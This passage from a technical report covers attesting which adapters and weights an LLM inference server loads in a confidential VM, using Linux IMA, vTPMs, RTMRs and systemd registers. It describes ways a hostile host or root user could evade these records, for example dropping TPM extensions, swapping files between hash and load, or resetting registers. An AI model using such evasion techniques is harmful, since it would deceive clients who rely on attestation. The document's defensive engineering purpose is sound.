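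IMA does not record reads from tmpfs, even by root. Linux keeps this filesystem in memory and normally uses it for `/run` and often for `/tmp`. The policy excludes it because temporary files rarely have digests that a verifier could recognise. In January 2025, a Linux kernel change narrowed the exclusion to FILE_CHECK, so IMA now records programs that run from tmpfs, but not an adapter that a service downloads there and reads.

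### Encrypted, remote and host-controlled files

When weights are encrypted, IMA's digest depends on what decrypts them. If the kernel decrypts the disk, IMA hashes the decrypted file, because it reads through the same filesystem as vLLM. If the application decrypts the file in its own memory, IMA can hash only the encrypted version. An adapter encrypted separately for two customers would then have two digests, neither matching the digest of the decrypted weights. In a service like that of Li and colleagues, where adapters stay encrypted until the verifier releases a key, the loader needs to measure the decrypted bytes.

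A trainer can send weights straight into a running server without using a file, as in NVIDIA's guide to reinforcement learning. If the server instead saves the weights to disk and then opens the file, IMA can measure them in the usual way.

Some services mount a remote storage bucket as a local directory, often using FUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program supply a filesystem's contents. That program can return one version of a file when IMA hashes it and another when vLLM reads it. On some FUSE filesystems, the kernel measures a file again at each open because it can't detect changes there, but the program can still return different contents after the measurement. Copying the adapter to a local disk and loading the copy would be safer.

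Local disks have a related weakness in a confidential VM, because the host supplies them. The kernel normally keeps recently read data in memory, so vLLM gets the same bytes that IMA hashed. If the model is very large, however, the kernel may discard parts of the file to free memory and later read them from disk again. A malicious host could return different bytes the second time. dm-verity, which Tinfoil uses for its weights, prevents this by checking each block as the kernel reads it from disk.

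A service could attach a new dm-verity volume after boot for each model it adds, and IMA can record this too. According to *Policy Syntax* in the IMA documentation, the rule `measure func=CRITICAL_DATA` covers changes to the kernel's device-mapper state, which includes dm-verity volumes. The record then describes the volume instead of the individual files on it.

### A rule for an adapter directory

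An IMA rule can't name a directory. The simplest substitute is to give the adapters their own filesystem, mount it at `/srv/adapters`, and write a rule for that filesystem:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6 template=ima-ng
```

All the conditions in a rule have to match before IMA acts on it.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `measure` | Add a record to the log and extend the PCR |
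| `func=FILE_CHECK` | Apply the rule when a program opens a file |
| `mask=^MAY_READ` | Match any open that includes reading; without the `^`, an open for both reading and writing would not match |
| `fsuuid=...` | Match files on the filesystem with this identifier, which `blkid` prints |
| `template=ima-ng` | Use the record format shown earlier |

The rule applies to every user, so vLLM does not need root access to be covered. The rule also covers the adapter's configuration file, which can be as important as the weights because it normally determines the scaling factor $\lambda$.

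A rule based on the filesystem can miss files in two ways. vLLM's `lora_path` can point anywhere, so an operator could load an adapter from another disk. The host could also supply a disk with a different identifier. If the VM mounts whatever disk it finds, the rule won't match any files on that disk, and vLLM will work normally while IMA records none of them. The boot image should therefore select the disk by its identifier and refuse to start the service if that disk is missing.

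The alternative is to follow the server instead of the disk. If vLLM runs as user 1001, this rule records every regular file it reads:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=1001
```

This rule measures adapters on any filesystem, as well as Python plugins, unless an earlier rule excludes them. IMA uses the first matching `measure` or `dont_measure` rule, so exclusions for kernel information files in `/proc` and `/sys` have to come first. An exclusion for tmpfs would leave adapters stored there unmeasured again. The rule also makes the log longer by adding cache and temporary files whose digests no verifier has in advance. It is probably still the better rule for a server that loads adapters at users' request, because it doesn't depend on the operator putting adapters in the right place.

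Either rule can include `pcr=` and another register's number, which would separate the adapters from the thousands of other records in PCR 10, though IMA would still keep a single log. Rules can also include `permit_directio`, which exempts files opened with `O_DIRECT`, a flag that bypasses the kernel's memory cache. Some fast weight loaders use this flag, so an adapter rule should omit `permit_directio`.

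A custom policy normally replaces the built-in rules. It has to repeat the rules for programs and libraries or IMA will stop recording them. After loading it, the operator can test it with the server's own account, here called `vllm`:

```
sudo -u vllm cat /srv/adapters/my-adapter.safetensors > /dev/null
grep my-adapter /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements
```

The test is worth repeating inside the server's container, because container systems often combine several directories into one filesystem, which may not have the identifier in the rule.

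The test also shows that an IMA record doesn't prove that vLLM loaded an adapter, because `cat` produced the record and a backup program could do the same. The record proves that some program opened the file, but it doesn't include the name under which vLLM serves the adapter or show whether vLLM accepted it.

IMA can also block files. An `appraise` rule with `appraise_type=imasig` makes the kernel refuse any file that lacks a valid signature stored alongside it. Such a rule suits a company that signs all its adapters, and it can be combined with a `measure` rule.

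### Files that change during use

A digest is of little use if the file changes while a program is reading it. IMA can't prevent this in general, but it records a violation when a file is open for reading and writing at the same time.

Suppose vLLM opens `my-adapter.safetensors` while a downloader still has it open for writing. IMA logs the file's name with a template hash of all zeros, but extends the PCR with all ones. A verifier replaying the log has to substitute ones for those zeros to get the correct PCR value.

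IMA then hashes the file's current contents and logs that digest too. If the downloader writes more data afterwards and vLLM has mapped the file, vLLM could use bytes that IMA never hashed. When the downloader closes the file, IMA marks it for measurement again, but adds the next record only when a program next opens the file. The log would then contain a violation, the digest of the partial file and the digest of the complete one, but these records would not show which bytes vLLM used.

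The operator also causes a violation by opening the adapter to overwrite it while vLLM already has it open. The kernel's name for this error is ToMToU, short for "time of measure, time of use". Sailer and colleagues limit how often IMA repeats either kind of violation, so the number of violations doesn't show how many times the programs had the file open at the same time.

A service can easily avoid both problems by having the downloader write to a temporary name on the same filesystem, close the file and then rename it to `my-adapter.safetensors`. A program that still has the old version open keeps using it, and the next open gets the complete new file. The downloader also has to close the file before checking its hash, because opening it for reading while it is still open for writing would itself cause a violation.

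The verifier decides how strictly to treat violations. If it rejects a VM after any violation, any program that can write to the adapter directory can take the service offline.

IMA also has to detect changes made after a program closes the file. A Linux kernel commit of 4 August 2026 fixed one such case. IMA now discards its earlier result as soon as a program requests truncation of a file, and measures the file again at the next open.

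### Repeated reads and large files

An AI service may open the same adapter hundreds of times a day. IMA avoids hundreds of identical records in two ways.

IMA keeps a note in memory that it has measured a file, and clears the note when the file changes. While the note remains, IMA doesn't hash the file again. If the kernel discards the note to free memory, IMA hashes the file again at the next open, but drops the new record if the log already contains a matching one. In Hallyn and colleagues' design, IMA also skips the PCR extension in that case, so the log and the PCR still agree.

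IMA's check for duplicate records includes the path, so copying an adapter to a new path produces a new record for the same weights. But if an operator replaces version 1 with version 2 and then restores version 1 at the original path, the restoration adds nothing to the log, so the log alone doesn't show which version is active. Building the kernel with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` turns this check off. Even then, reopening an unchanged file doesn't add a record, because the kernel keeps a note in memory that it has already measured the file.

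The kernel's fs-verity feature can avoid most of the repeated hashing of large files. It hashes a file in blocks, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. With 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, each block of hashes covers 128 blocks below it. A 16-gibibyte model has 4,194,304 data blocks. Their hashes fill 32,768 blocks, the next level fills 256, the next fills 2, and the last fits in one. The fs-verity digest is a hash of the root hash together with some information about the file.

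Building this tree requires one full read of the file. Afterwards, IMA can take the stored digest without reading the model again, even after a restart. The rule needs a different record format to show which type of digest it contains:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6 digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2
```

With fs-verity, the digest in the log starts with `verity:sha256:` instead of `sha256:`. It won't match the ordinary SHA-256 hash that a model's publisher may have posted, so the verifier needs a separate reference value. If fs-verity isn't enabled on a file, IMA records zeros, as it does for a violation.

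A VM that downloads a small adapter, loads it once and shuts down saves little time this way and benefits more from the added security. The kernel checks each block against the tree whenever it reads that block from disk, so a malicious host can't change the data between IMA's measurement and vLLM's read. The kernel also makes the file read-only, so later writes can't cause violations.

### Attesting the policy

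If a log has no record of adapter C, either nobody opened the adapter or the IMA policy had no rule for recording it. The verifier can't tell which without knowing the policy.

The boot measurements cover the kernel command line, which selects a built-in IMA policy, and they can cover a custom policy file in the boot image. But root may be able to load a different policy later. The `tcb` rules include `measure func=POLICY_CHECK`, which records a new policy when the kernel reads it from a file. Until recently, root could avoid this measurement by writing the rules directly to `/sys/kernel/security/ima/policy`. Bravi, who wrote the patches that fixed this, pointed out that the first such write could override the boot policy without IMA measuring the new one.

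The kernel developers committed the patches on 4 August 2026. With a POLICY_CHECK rule in place, IMA now records the policy text that a program writes. It does this before the kernel parses the text, and whether or not the kernel accepts the rules. The record, `ima_policy_written`, contains the text itself, so a verifier can read the rules. A second record, `ima_policy_loaded`, contains the policy that took effect. It needs a CRITICAL_DATA rule, which the kernel can add automatically on some systems if it doesn't require signed policies.

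An attacker with root access can still replace the policy, but IMA records the replacement in the PCR while the old rules still apply, before the attacker can use the new ones to hide anything.

Operators with older kernels can load their own policy early in boot. Later policies can then only append rules, and since IMA uses the first match, an added `dont_measure` can't cancel an earlier `measure`. Operators can also build the kernel without `CONFIG_IMA_WRITE_POLICY`, which allows only one custom policy per boot, or require a signature on every policy. An AI service rarely needs to change its IMA rules while running, so the one-policy limit seems a sensible default even with the new records.

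### IMA without a TPM

IMA follows a design from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. It keeps its log in kernel memory and uses a PCR to protect it. IMA can also run without a TPM. At startup, the kernel prints "No TPM chip found, activating TPM-bypass!" and continues. IMA still hashes files and fills its log, but the function that should extend the PCR does nothing and returns success. On a TDX machine with no vTPM, the operator could therefore send the hospital an invented IMA log, and the hospital could not detect the forgery from the TDX quote.

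Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a modified kernel that connects IMA to the RTMRs. Intel's engineers wrote a driver for the RTMRs and replaced IMA's PCR extension with a new function, `ima_rtmr_extend`. They also changed the template hash from SHA-1 to SHA-384 to match the RTMRs. The rest of IMA, including its policies, worked as before. Intel planned to have its attestation service compare the resulting measurements with a customer's reference values, and suggested measuring the service's client program in this way. Intel warned that the code might never become part of the standard kernel.

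Huawei took a more general approach. On 30 June 2025, Gong (2025), in *[PATCH -next RFC 0/4] IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework*, proposed separating IMA from the TPM code. Each kind of protected register would have its own driver, and every driver would provide IMA with the same set of functions. The four patches converted the TPM code to this design, and drivers for Intel TDX and Huawei's own VirtCCA could be added later.

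James Bottomley, who had earlier questioned the value of writing to RTMRs without a log, objected the same day that Gong was building a second system alongside TSM, the kernel's existing framework for confidential VMs (Bottomley, 2025). TSM already supplied the interface for requesting quotes and the files for extending RTMRs. It could in principle support TPMs too, so he thought IMA should use it instead.

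Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, answered a week later with conditions. Zohar (2025) wanted the existing security guarantees to survive, or a clear explanation of any that didn't. A kernel whose command line didn't specify a register type should use the TPM, for instance. Zohar also asked whether Gong expected IMA to use several types at once. The question is a practical one for clouds where a VM has both a vTPM and RTMRs, since IMA would have to extend both in the same order to keep one log valid for each. (Zohar also advised against the acronym RoT, which people would pronounce as a word.)

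None of these objections rules out the idea, and Bottomley's gives a fairly clear direction for another attempt. But mainline IMA still depended on a TPM in August 2026. A Linux kernel commit from that month describes IMA as recording its measurements in TPM PCRs, and work on IMA that year was mainly on policies, signatures and log handling.

The operator of a TDX machine could maintain a modified kernel like Intel's. The launch and boot measurements would identify it, but verifiers would have to accept that particular kernel, and the operator would have to update the patch for each new release. Alternatively, a program could watch the IMA log and extend RTMR3 with each new record. The program would act only after IMA had allowed the file to be opened, so an attacker who stopped the program first could load adapters without changing RTMR3.

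Intel's paper expected a simpler solution. Once TDX machines had a vTPM, IMA could use its PCRs without any changes to the kernel.

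## Virtual TPM registers and who protects them

A virtual TPM (vTPM) is a program that behaves like a TPM chip and serves one virtual machine. Its PCRs are values in the program's memory, so whoever controls that memory can change them. An adapter log backed by a vTPM may therefore be strong evidence on one cloud and nearly worthless on another, even though both VMs show the same device, `/dev/tpm0`.

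### Extending and quoting a PCR

The command TPM2_PCR_Extend takes the number of a PCR and a digest for each bank that the caller wants to extend. TPM2_Quote signs the state of selected PCRs together with a nonce. These commands record an adapter in PCR 8 and then request a quote:

```
D=$(sha256sum /srv/adapters/my-adapter.safetensors | cut -d' ' -f1)
tpm2_pcrextend 8:sha256=$D
tpm2_quote -c ak.ctx -l sha256:4,8,11 -q "$NONCE" -m quote.msg -s quote.sig
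```

The file `ak.ctx` refers to the attestation key, which the vTPM uses to sign quotes. The signed message contains one hash computed over all selected PCRs. The service normally sends the individual values too, so the verifier can tell which log is wrong if replay fails.

A TDX quote always includes all four RTMRs, but a TPM quote covers only the PCRs and banks that the caller lists, according to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_quote(1)*. The verifier has to check that list, because an operator could hide every adapter by leaving out PCR 8. It also has to check the bank, because the commands above extend only the SHA-256 one. If the vTPM also has a SHA-384 bank, PCR 8 is still zero there, and a quote from that bank would match an empty adapter log.

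### Which PCRs are left for adapters

The operating system may use PCRs 8 to 15 of a TPM's 24. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists the programs that already extend them on Linux. Several of these programs are part of systemd, the startup software.

| PCR | Main uses on Linux |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Firmware, its settings, and code and data from pluggable hardware |
| 4 and 5 | Bootloader, partition table and bootloader settings |
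| 6 | A separator that systemd adds |
| 7 | Secure-boot state |
| 8 | Commands and kernel command line from the GRUB bootloader |
| 9 | Files that GRUB reads, the kernel's initial files, and the set-up of systemd's extra registers |
| 10 | IMA |
| 11 | Kernel image and boot phases, from systemd |
| 12 | Kernel command line, credentials and add-ons, from systemd |
| 13 | System extension images, from systemd |
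| 14 | Certificates from the shim bootloader |
| 15 | Disk encryption key, machine identifier and file systems, from systemd |

All eight registers are assigned, but few machines use all of them. PCR 8 is probably the best choice on a VM that boots without GRUB. systemd doesn't put its separator there, so the register should still be zero when the adapter loader starts. Lacko and Švenda found that systemd's own bootloader extended PCR 8 before version 251, so old images are an exception.

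The registers above 15 are poor substitutes. Any program with access to the TPM can reset PCRs 16 and 23, and the TPM standards reserve PCRs 17 to 22 for a special launch procedure that VMs rarely use.

Programs can share a PCR if each finishes its measurements before the next one starts. In PCR 9, for example, GRUB's measurements all come before systemd's, so a verifier can replay one log after the other. Adapters load at unpredictable times. If a loader and another program both extended PCR 15 while the service ran, and each kept its own log, the verifier wouldn't know how to interleave the entries. Sharing can also lock an operator out of a disk. An operator can set a TPM to release the disk's decryption key only while certain PCRs have expected values, and measuring an adapter into one of those PCRs would change its value.

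### systemd's log and its extra registers

A verifier already has to collect several logs. Lacko and Švenda found that the firmware's TPM log omitted measurements made by IMA and by systemd's programs in the running system. Since version 255, systemd has recorded its measurements in a separate log, `/run/log/systemd/tpm2-measure.log`; earlier versions wrote them only to systemd's general journal.

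An adapter loader can use systemd's log instead of keeping its own:

```
/usr/lib/systemd/systemd-pcrextend --pcr=8 "adapter:my-adapter:sha256:$D"
```

This command hashes the text, extends every enabled bank and adds a log entry. According to systemd's manual, it locks the log file while it does so. A service can take a shared lock on the same file while it fetches a quote and copies the log, which prevents the mismatch that can occur with RTMRs. The loader should leave out the `--graceful` option, which makes the command report success when there is no TPM. The loader should also check that PCR 8 has changed, because by default systemd skips measurements if its boot component, systemd-stub, didn't start the kernel.

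systemd 259 added a way to create more registers. A TPM has a small storage area divided into numbered slots, called NV indexes (NV for non-volatile). A slot can have a type that only allows extending, so that it works much like a PCR. systemd calls such a slot an NvPCR. To define one, an operator writes a short file with a name, a slot number and a hash algorithm. The loader can then use `--nvpcr=adapters` in place of `--pcr=8`.

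Anyone with access to the TPM can reset an NvPCR to zero by deleting and recreating it, a weakness that real PCRs lack. An attacker who had loaded adapter C could reset the register this way and then record only adapters A and B.

In version 259, systemd extended each new NvPCR with a secret before anything else, so an attacker who didn't know the secret could not rebuild the register. But systemd kept the secret in files on the machine. According to its documentation, any process that could read the secret and use the TPM could replay the register with its own content. A root user can do both, so the design didn't protect old entries from an attacker who later gained root access.

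systemd's current documentation describes a better method. Each slot has a write policy that permits the first write only during the initial stage of boot, and later writes at any time. If an attacker recreates the slot while the service is running, nobody can make that first write. The attacker could choose a looser policy, but the TPM computes a slot's name by hashing its attributes, including the policy. systemd extends the original name into PCR 9 at boot, so the new name won't match.

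The verifier needs two signed statements to check this, because an ordinary quote doesn't include NV indexes. A quote of the PCRs protects the index's original name and the boot records. A separate command, described in tpm2-tools' *tpm2_nvcertify(1)*, signs the index's contents. The operator also has to define the index in the boot image, because nobody can initialise a new one later.

Two existing NvPCRs are close to what an AI service needs. The `login` register records each user once per boot, in the order they log in. The `verity` register, added in version 260, records dm-verity volumes. Before certain systemd components activate such a volume, they extend the register with its name, root hash and information about its signatures. A model packed into a dm-verity volume would get an entry without a custom loader. As with IMA, though, the entry wouldn't prove that vLLM loaded the model.

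NvPCRs only partly relieve the shortage. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) described them as "still too few", and systemd developer Lennart Poettering (pid_eins, 2026) wrote that NV space is also very scarce. Since systemd version 261, operators can give each NvPCR a priority. If space runs out at boot, systemd skips the least important ones and continues, so the loader has to refuse to start if its register is missing. A vTPM's storage is only memory, so it could be larger than a physical TPM's, but a customer who rents a VM usually can't change it.

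The shortage of registers limits an AI service less than it might seem, because one register can protect a log of any length. The service needs only one register that no other program extends.

### Three places to run a vTPM

A real TPM is a separate chip, and neither the operating system nor the cloud provider's software can edit its registers. A vTPM needs other protection, and how well it is protected depends on where it runs.

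| Location of the vTPM | What the host can do to a PCR | What root inside the VM can do to a PCR |
|---|---|---|
| The host's hypervisor software | Set it to any value, restore an old value, or forge a quote | Extend it |
| A more privileged layer inside the confidential VM | Nothing, except stop the whole VM | Extend it |
| An ordinary process inside the VM | Nothing directly, but it may be able to tamper with saved state | Set it to any value, restore an old value, or forge a quote |

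Anyone who can extend a PCR can also add false entries, as with an RTMR.

In the first arrangement, which is common for ordinary VMs, the emulator QEMU passes the VM's TPM commands through a socket to a program called swtpm on the same host. To study boot measurements, Lacko and Švenda inserted a relay into this socket and captured every command without changing anything in the VM. They only observed the traffic, but their design allows add-on modules that alter it. A hostile host could use a similar relay to discard the extension for adapter C and return success.

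systemd 261 can start swtpm inside the VM, as a fallback for machines that have no TPM. The operator has to enable this on the kernel command line. The systemd release notes warn that its security is in no way equivalent to a hardware TPM's. An attacker with root access can read the signing key from the process's memory, or restart the process to reset the PCRs and then extend them with an innocent history. systemd encrypts the vTPM's saved state, but puts it on the boot partition, which the host usually supplies in a confidential VM. The key comes from a secret that the firmware stores, so its safety depends on who can read the firmware's storage.

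The right choice depends partly on whom the client distrusts. If the hospital trusts the cloud company but not the AI company renting the VM, a vTPM on the host is useful because the AI company can't edit its registers. A vTPM that runs as an ordinary process in the VM is protected from the cloud company but not from the AI company, which controls the process. A privileged layer inside the VM protects the registers from both companies if its code is sound.

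Some designs put the vTPM in a separate protected program or a second confidential VM. The vTPM and the VM that uses it then have to identify each other and encrypt their connection, and the design also needs a safe place to store the vTPM's state.

*Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (Ozga, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2023) shows why storing the registers is difficult. In its system, WAWEL, a pool of security processors performs TPM operations for many VMs. The processors don't have room for every VM's registers, so each VM keeps its own register state and sends it with every request. An authentication code prevents changes to the state, but an old copy is still valid. In the toy example, the register contains 41 after adapter A loads and 43 after B. An attacker who saved the state containing 41 could send it again after B loaded, and the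 record of B would disappear.

To prevent this, the VM has to delete each old state before it runs newly measured code, or the processor has to keep a counter that invalidates old copies. An attacker could also request a fresh state and extend it with the measurements of a good machine, so the processor has to restrict who can create new states or start each one with a random value that the verifier knows.

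### How the hardware vouches for a vTPM

Putting a vTPM in the right place helps a client only if the client can verify where it is. A manufacturer normally certifies a TPM chip's key, but a vTPM created at boot has no manufacturer to certify its key, so a valid quote could come from any copy of swtpm, running anywhere.

Presenting a hardware report alongside the quote doesn't solve this by itself. According to OpenNET's *Выпуск системного менеджера systemd 262* (2026), systemd 262 can sign its system reports either with a TPM or through the kernel's interface for confidential VMs. But two valid signatures may come from different machines, unless one signed report identifies the key used to sign the other. The hardware report has to attest to both the vTPM's code and its key.

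Narayanan, Almási and colleagues built this link on AMD hardware in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023). SEV-SNP divides a confidential VM into four privilege levels, from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3. Their vTPM runs in VMPL0, and the customer's kernel runs in VMPL1. The vTPM is ephemeral (an e-vTPM), so it creates new keys at every boot and saves nothing.

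1. Before the VM starts, AMD's security processor hashes the initial software, including the vTPM, into the launch measurement.
2. The vTPM starts and generates an endorsement key, the key pair that serves as its identity. It takes random numbers directly from the processor, so the host can't choose them.
3. The vTPM requests a hardware report and puts a hash of the public endorsement key in the report data. The signed report also contains the launch measurement and the privilege level of the software that requested it.
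4. The vTPM stores the report in the slot where a TPM chip would keep its manufacturer's certificate.
5. Software in the VM sends the report, the endorsement key and an attestation key to a registration server. The server checks the report and encrypts a secret that only a TPM holding both keys can recover. If the secret comes back, the server accepts the attestation key.
6. The verifier sends a nonce and a list of PCRs. The vTPM signs a quote with the attestation key, and the verifier replays the logs.

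The prototype used Keylime, an open-source attestation system. The main change to Keylime was to make its registration server check AMD's report instead of a manufacturer's certificate.

The server has to check every part of the report, because each omission permits a different attack.

| If nobody checks | An attacker can |
|---|---|
| The launch measurement | Start the VM without the protected vTPM, so that the ordinary kernel runs in VMPL0 and can vouch for a false one |
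| The privilege level | Use root access to run a false vTPM in the VM and obtain a genuine AMD report for its key |
| The endorsement key's hash | Present a genuine report from another VM or an earlier boot |
| The link between the two keys | Sign quotes with a key that doesn't belong to this vTPM |

The host has to relay control between the kernel and the vTPM, but the commands and responses stay in the VM's encrypted memory. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the host can't drop a single command without halting the VM. An attacker with root privileges can't access VMPL0 to change the register or copy the key.

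The registers' security depends heavily on the vTPM's code. The prototype added about 1,500 lines to AMD's software for VMPL0, together with a small C library, a cryptography library and Microsoft's reference TPM. Narayanan and colleagues assume that the last two have no bugs. The design also relies on good random numbers. Some AMD processors once had a fault that made the random-number instruction return a constant, which could let an attacker guess the vTPM's keys. Mixing in a second source, such as a key from the security processor, would reduce this risk.

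New keys at each boot make a reset easy to detect, because the PCRs can't return to zero without the endorsement key changing too. But the e-vTPM loses any secret it held at each restart. To unlock an encrypted disk afterward, the owner has to attest the VM again and then encrypt an intermediate key for the new vTPM. An AI service that restarts unattended will need an automated key server to do this.

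Google Cloud's TDX machines link the evidence in the opposite direction, by including a hash of the TDX quote in the vTPM quote. This ties the PCR values to one TDX quote, but the TDX quote doesn't identify the vTPM's key or measure its code, so the verifier has to trust Google for both. Narayanan and colleagues described Google's vTPM on older AMD machines as managed by the hypervisor. If the TDX machines work the same way, a hostile host could take a genuine TDX quote, set the PCRs to match a false adapter log, and have the vTPM sign the PCR values together with the quote's hash.

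A client who distrusts the cloud would do better to require the adapter record in RTMR3, if the VM allows it. But the verifier shouldn't assume that the RTMRs and PCRs contain the same boot records. Before version 261, systemd's boot component measured some items, including add-ons to the kernel's initial files, only into the TPM. The fix changed the expected RTMR values.

### How long an extension takes

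Speed is unlikely to decide whether a service can use a vTPM. Ozga and colleagues found that it took 1 millisecond to extend a register with WAWEL and 9 milliseconds with a hardware TPM. A signed quote took 5 milliseconds with WAWEL and 209 with the hardware TPM. One WAWEL security processor could handle 20,000 extensions per second. The published measurements are from 2023 prototypes, so current systems may differ.

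Narayanan and colleagues tested the e-vTPM on a server with two 32-core AMD EPYC 7543 processors, repeating each command 3,000 times in each of three runs. The e-vTPM extended a PCR 1.8 times as fast as a vTPM on the host and produced quotes five times as fast. A separate machine with a TPM chip took 9.4 milliseconds per extension and 262 milliseconds per quote.

The e-vTPM paper reports that the chip was 3,900 times slower than the e-vTPM for extensions and 25,000 times slower for quotes. Those ratios imply that the e-vTPM extended a PCR in 2.4 microseconds and signed a quote in about 10 microseconds. Such times are hard to believe because the test started a command-line program for each operation. The paper also describes physical TPMs in general as "an order of magnitude slower". If the e-vTPM's times were in milliseconds instead, the ratios would be 3.9 and 25, and an extension would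 take 2.4 milliseconds, fairly close to WAWEL's result.

Even the chip is fast enough for adapters, because it adds only about 9 milliseconds to the time spent hashing the file. The delay is more noticeable when IMA records thousands of small files. Extending a PCR for 5,000 files would take about 47 seconds with the chip and 5 seconds at WAWEL's speed.

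## Measuring an adapter, fine-tune or plugin before it is used

RTMRs and PCRs accept any digest that software supplies. Whether a digest describes the adapter that the inference engine received depends on the loader. A safe loader works in this order:

1. It reads the whole adapter into the VM's protected memory.
2. It hashes those bytes.
3. It writes a record containing the hash to the event log.
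4. It extends the register with the record's digest.
5. It passes the same bytes to the engine.

In outline:

```python
def load(name, source):
    data = read_all(source)
    record = make_record(name, sha384(data))
    with register_lock:
        append_to_log(record)
        extend_register(sha384(record))
    engine.load(name, data)
```

The service holds the same lock while it fetches a quote and copies the log. If any line raises an error, the function ends before the engine receives the adapter.

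### What fails in a different order

| Change to the order | Result |
|---|---|
| Hash the file on disk, then read it into memory | The file can change between the two reads, so the log may describe bytes that the engine never received |
| Write the record before hashing | The loader has no digest of its own yet, and can only copy one from whoever requested the load |
| Extend the register before writing to the log | A crash between the two steps can leave a digest in the register that is missing from the log, and replay then fails |
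| Load the adapter before extending the register | The engine can answer prompts with an adapter that no quote covers, and a plugin can run before anything records it |
| Keep the order, but let the engine reopen the file | The engine may get different bytes from the ones the loader hashed |

Recording an adapter before using it is the safe order, but it can still produce a misleading log. If the engine then rejects the adapter, the log lists one that never ran. An extra entry is much less serious than a missing one, and the loader can record the failure too.

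Recording the raw bytes before parsing them also protects the record from a malicious file. Such a file might exploit a bug in the parser and take over the process, but if the loader has already extended the register, the attacker can't remove the file's digest from the history.

Reading a file twice creates a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, in which a program checks something and then uses it, assuming it hasn't changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents that operate web browsers, explains that anyone who can change a directory can change which file a path leads to. Suppose `/srv/adapters/my-adapter` is a link to version 1. The loader follows the link, hashes version 1 and records the hash. An attacker then points the link at version 2, and vLLM loads version 2. The log still replays correctly, but it shows that version 1 was loaded.

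Programmers often make such an attack harder by shortening the time between the check and the use. This gives a confidential VM only weak protection, because the host may supply the disk and can then return different data for two reads, however close together they are.

*Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) deals with a similar attack on shared data, in which a supplier submits clean files for checking and replaces them before publication. The system records a digest of each file it checks, then hashes the files it is about to publish. In a test that altered a file after it had passed, the system refused to publish. A loader that can't avoid a second read could use this method by hashing the bytes the engine loaded and stopping the service if the hash doesn't match the recorded digest.

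vLLM makes a second read hard to avoid because its load request takes a path. The loader can write the bytes it has hashed to a tmpfs directory and give vLLM that path. Only the loader's account should be able to write there. The operator also has to turn off swap, as Li and colleagues do, or Linux might move the files to a disk that the host controls. The copy should stay in place for as long as vLLM offers the adapter, since vLLM may need to read it again after dropping it from its own cache.

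If a model is too large to fit in memory twice, the loader can hash each piece as it copies it to the engine, provided the engine answers no prompts until the loader has finished the hash and extended the register. This is acceptable for weights, which do nothing until a prompt arrives, but not for a plugin, which can act as soon as it starts. Alternatively, the loader can use a dm-verity volume and record its root hash before reading any weights.

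### A loader that never reopens a path

Li and colleagues' November 2026 study of private adapters describes a loader that avoids the second read. It uses OpenVINO, an inference library that can build a model from data in memory. The loader checks that $H(b) = h_b$, where $b$ is the data in memory and $h_b$ is the approved digest, and then builds the model from $b$. It handles the base weights, tokenizer and configuration files this way.

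The adapter arrives encrypted, and the loader decrypts it in memory without writing the decrypted adapter to disk. Decryption succeeds only if the adapter's identifier and its expected SHA-256 digest match the values its owner used for encryption, so nobody can present one adapter under another's name. The loader then checks the names of the adapter's target layers, the shapes and number types of its matrices, its rank and its scale.

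Li and colleagues tested the checks with packages that had a wrong identifier, digest, key or size. The receiving program rejected all four kinds for each of the three models before the service became ready. These tests ran outside the cloud VM and covered errors that the program was written to detect, so they are weak evidence that it would stop more inventive attacks.

| Model | Mean time from receiving the key to being ready | Peak memory of the inference process |
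|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.40 s | 5.77 GiB |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.19 s | 18.77 GiB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.98 s | 24.36 GiB |

The times include decrypting the adapter and building the model, so hashing accounts for only part of them. With the largest model, the whole VM used 29.32 GiB on a 32 GB machine, which left little memory for extra copies.

The service checks one adapter as it loads and does not extend the adapter's digest into an RTMR. The client and the adapter's owner replay the RTMRs only for boot events. This is enough for a VM with one adapter that both approved in advance. A service that loads more adapters later could use the same loader, but it would have to write a log record and extend RTMR3 after checking an adapter's bytes and before attaching it. Li and colleagues add that serving several customers' adapters together would require separate keys and separate caches of the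 model's intermediate results for each customer.

### Why every route has to pass through a measured loader

Even a perfect loader is no help if an adapter can reach the engine without it. The case for covering every route rests on four premises:

1. A register changes only when software extends it. The processor doesn't detect new weights entering the engine's memory.
2. A load therefore leaves a record only if some code on its route makes one.
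3. The verifier can rely on that code only if it knows which code it is. The launch measurement or an earlier log entry has to identify it.
4. If a route has no such code, an artifact can arrive by that route without changing the log or the register.

A single open route therefore makes the log unreliable as a complete list. An honest operator's log might still be complete, but the verifier could not know that.

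The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because evidence of a load could come from elsewhere. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record files as programs open them, but IMA is then itself the measured code that the load passes through, and it covers only files. A verifier could also send test prompts and compare the answers with expected ones. This might expose a crude swap, but probably not an adapter that behaves differently only when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

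Covering every loading route is necessary but not sufficient, because the digest describes the bytes only as they were when the loader hashed them. An attacker who later gains control of the engine's process can change the weights in memory without loading anything.

SGLang is a good test case because it has three ways to replace a model's weights while the server runs. Its documentation describes them for reinforcement learning, where a trainer produces new weights after every step.

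| Route | Source of the weights | What a measured loader would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| From disk | A path in the request | Read and hash the files, then pass on the same bytes |
| From tensor | A training process that shares GPU memory with the server | Hash the tensors in GPU memory, or hash a private copy and load that |
| From distributed | A group of training machines on a network | Hash the tensors after they arrive |

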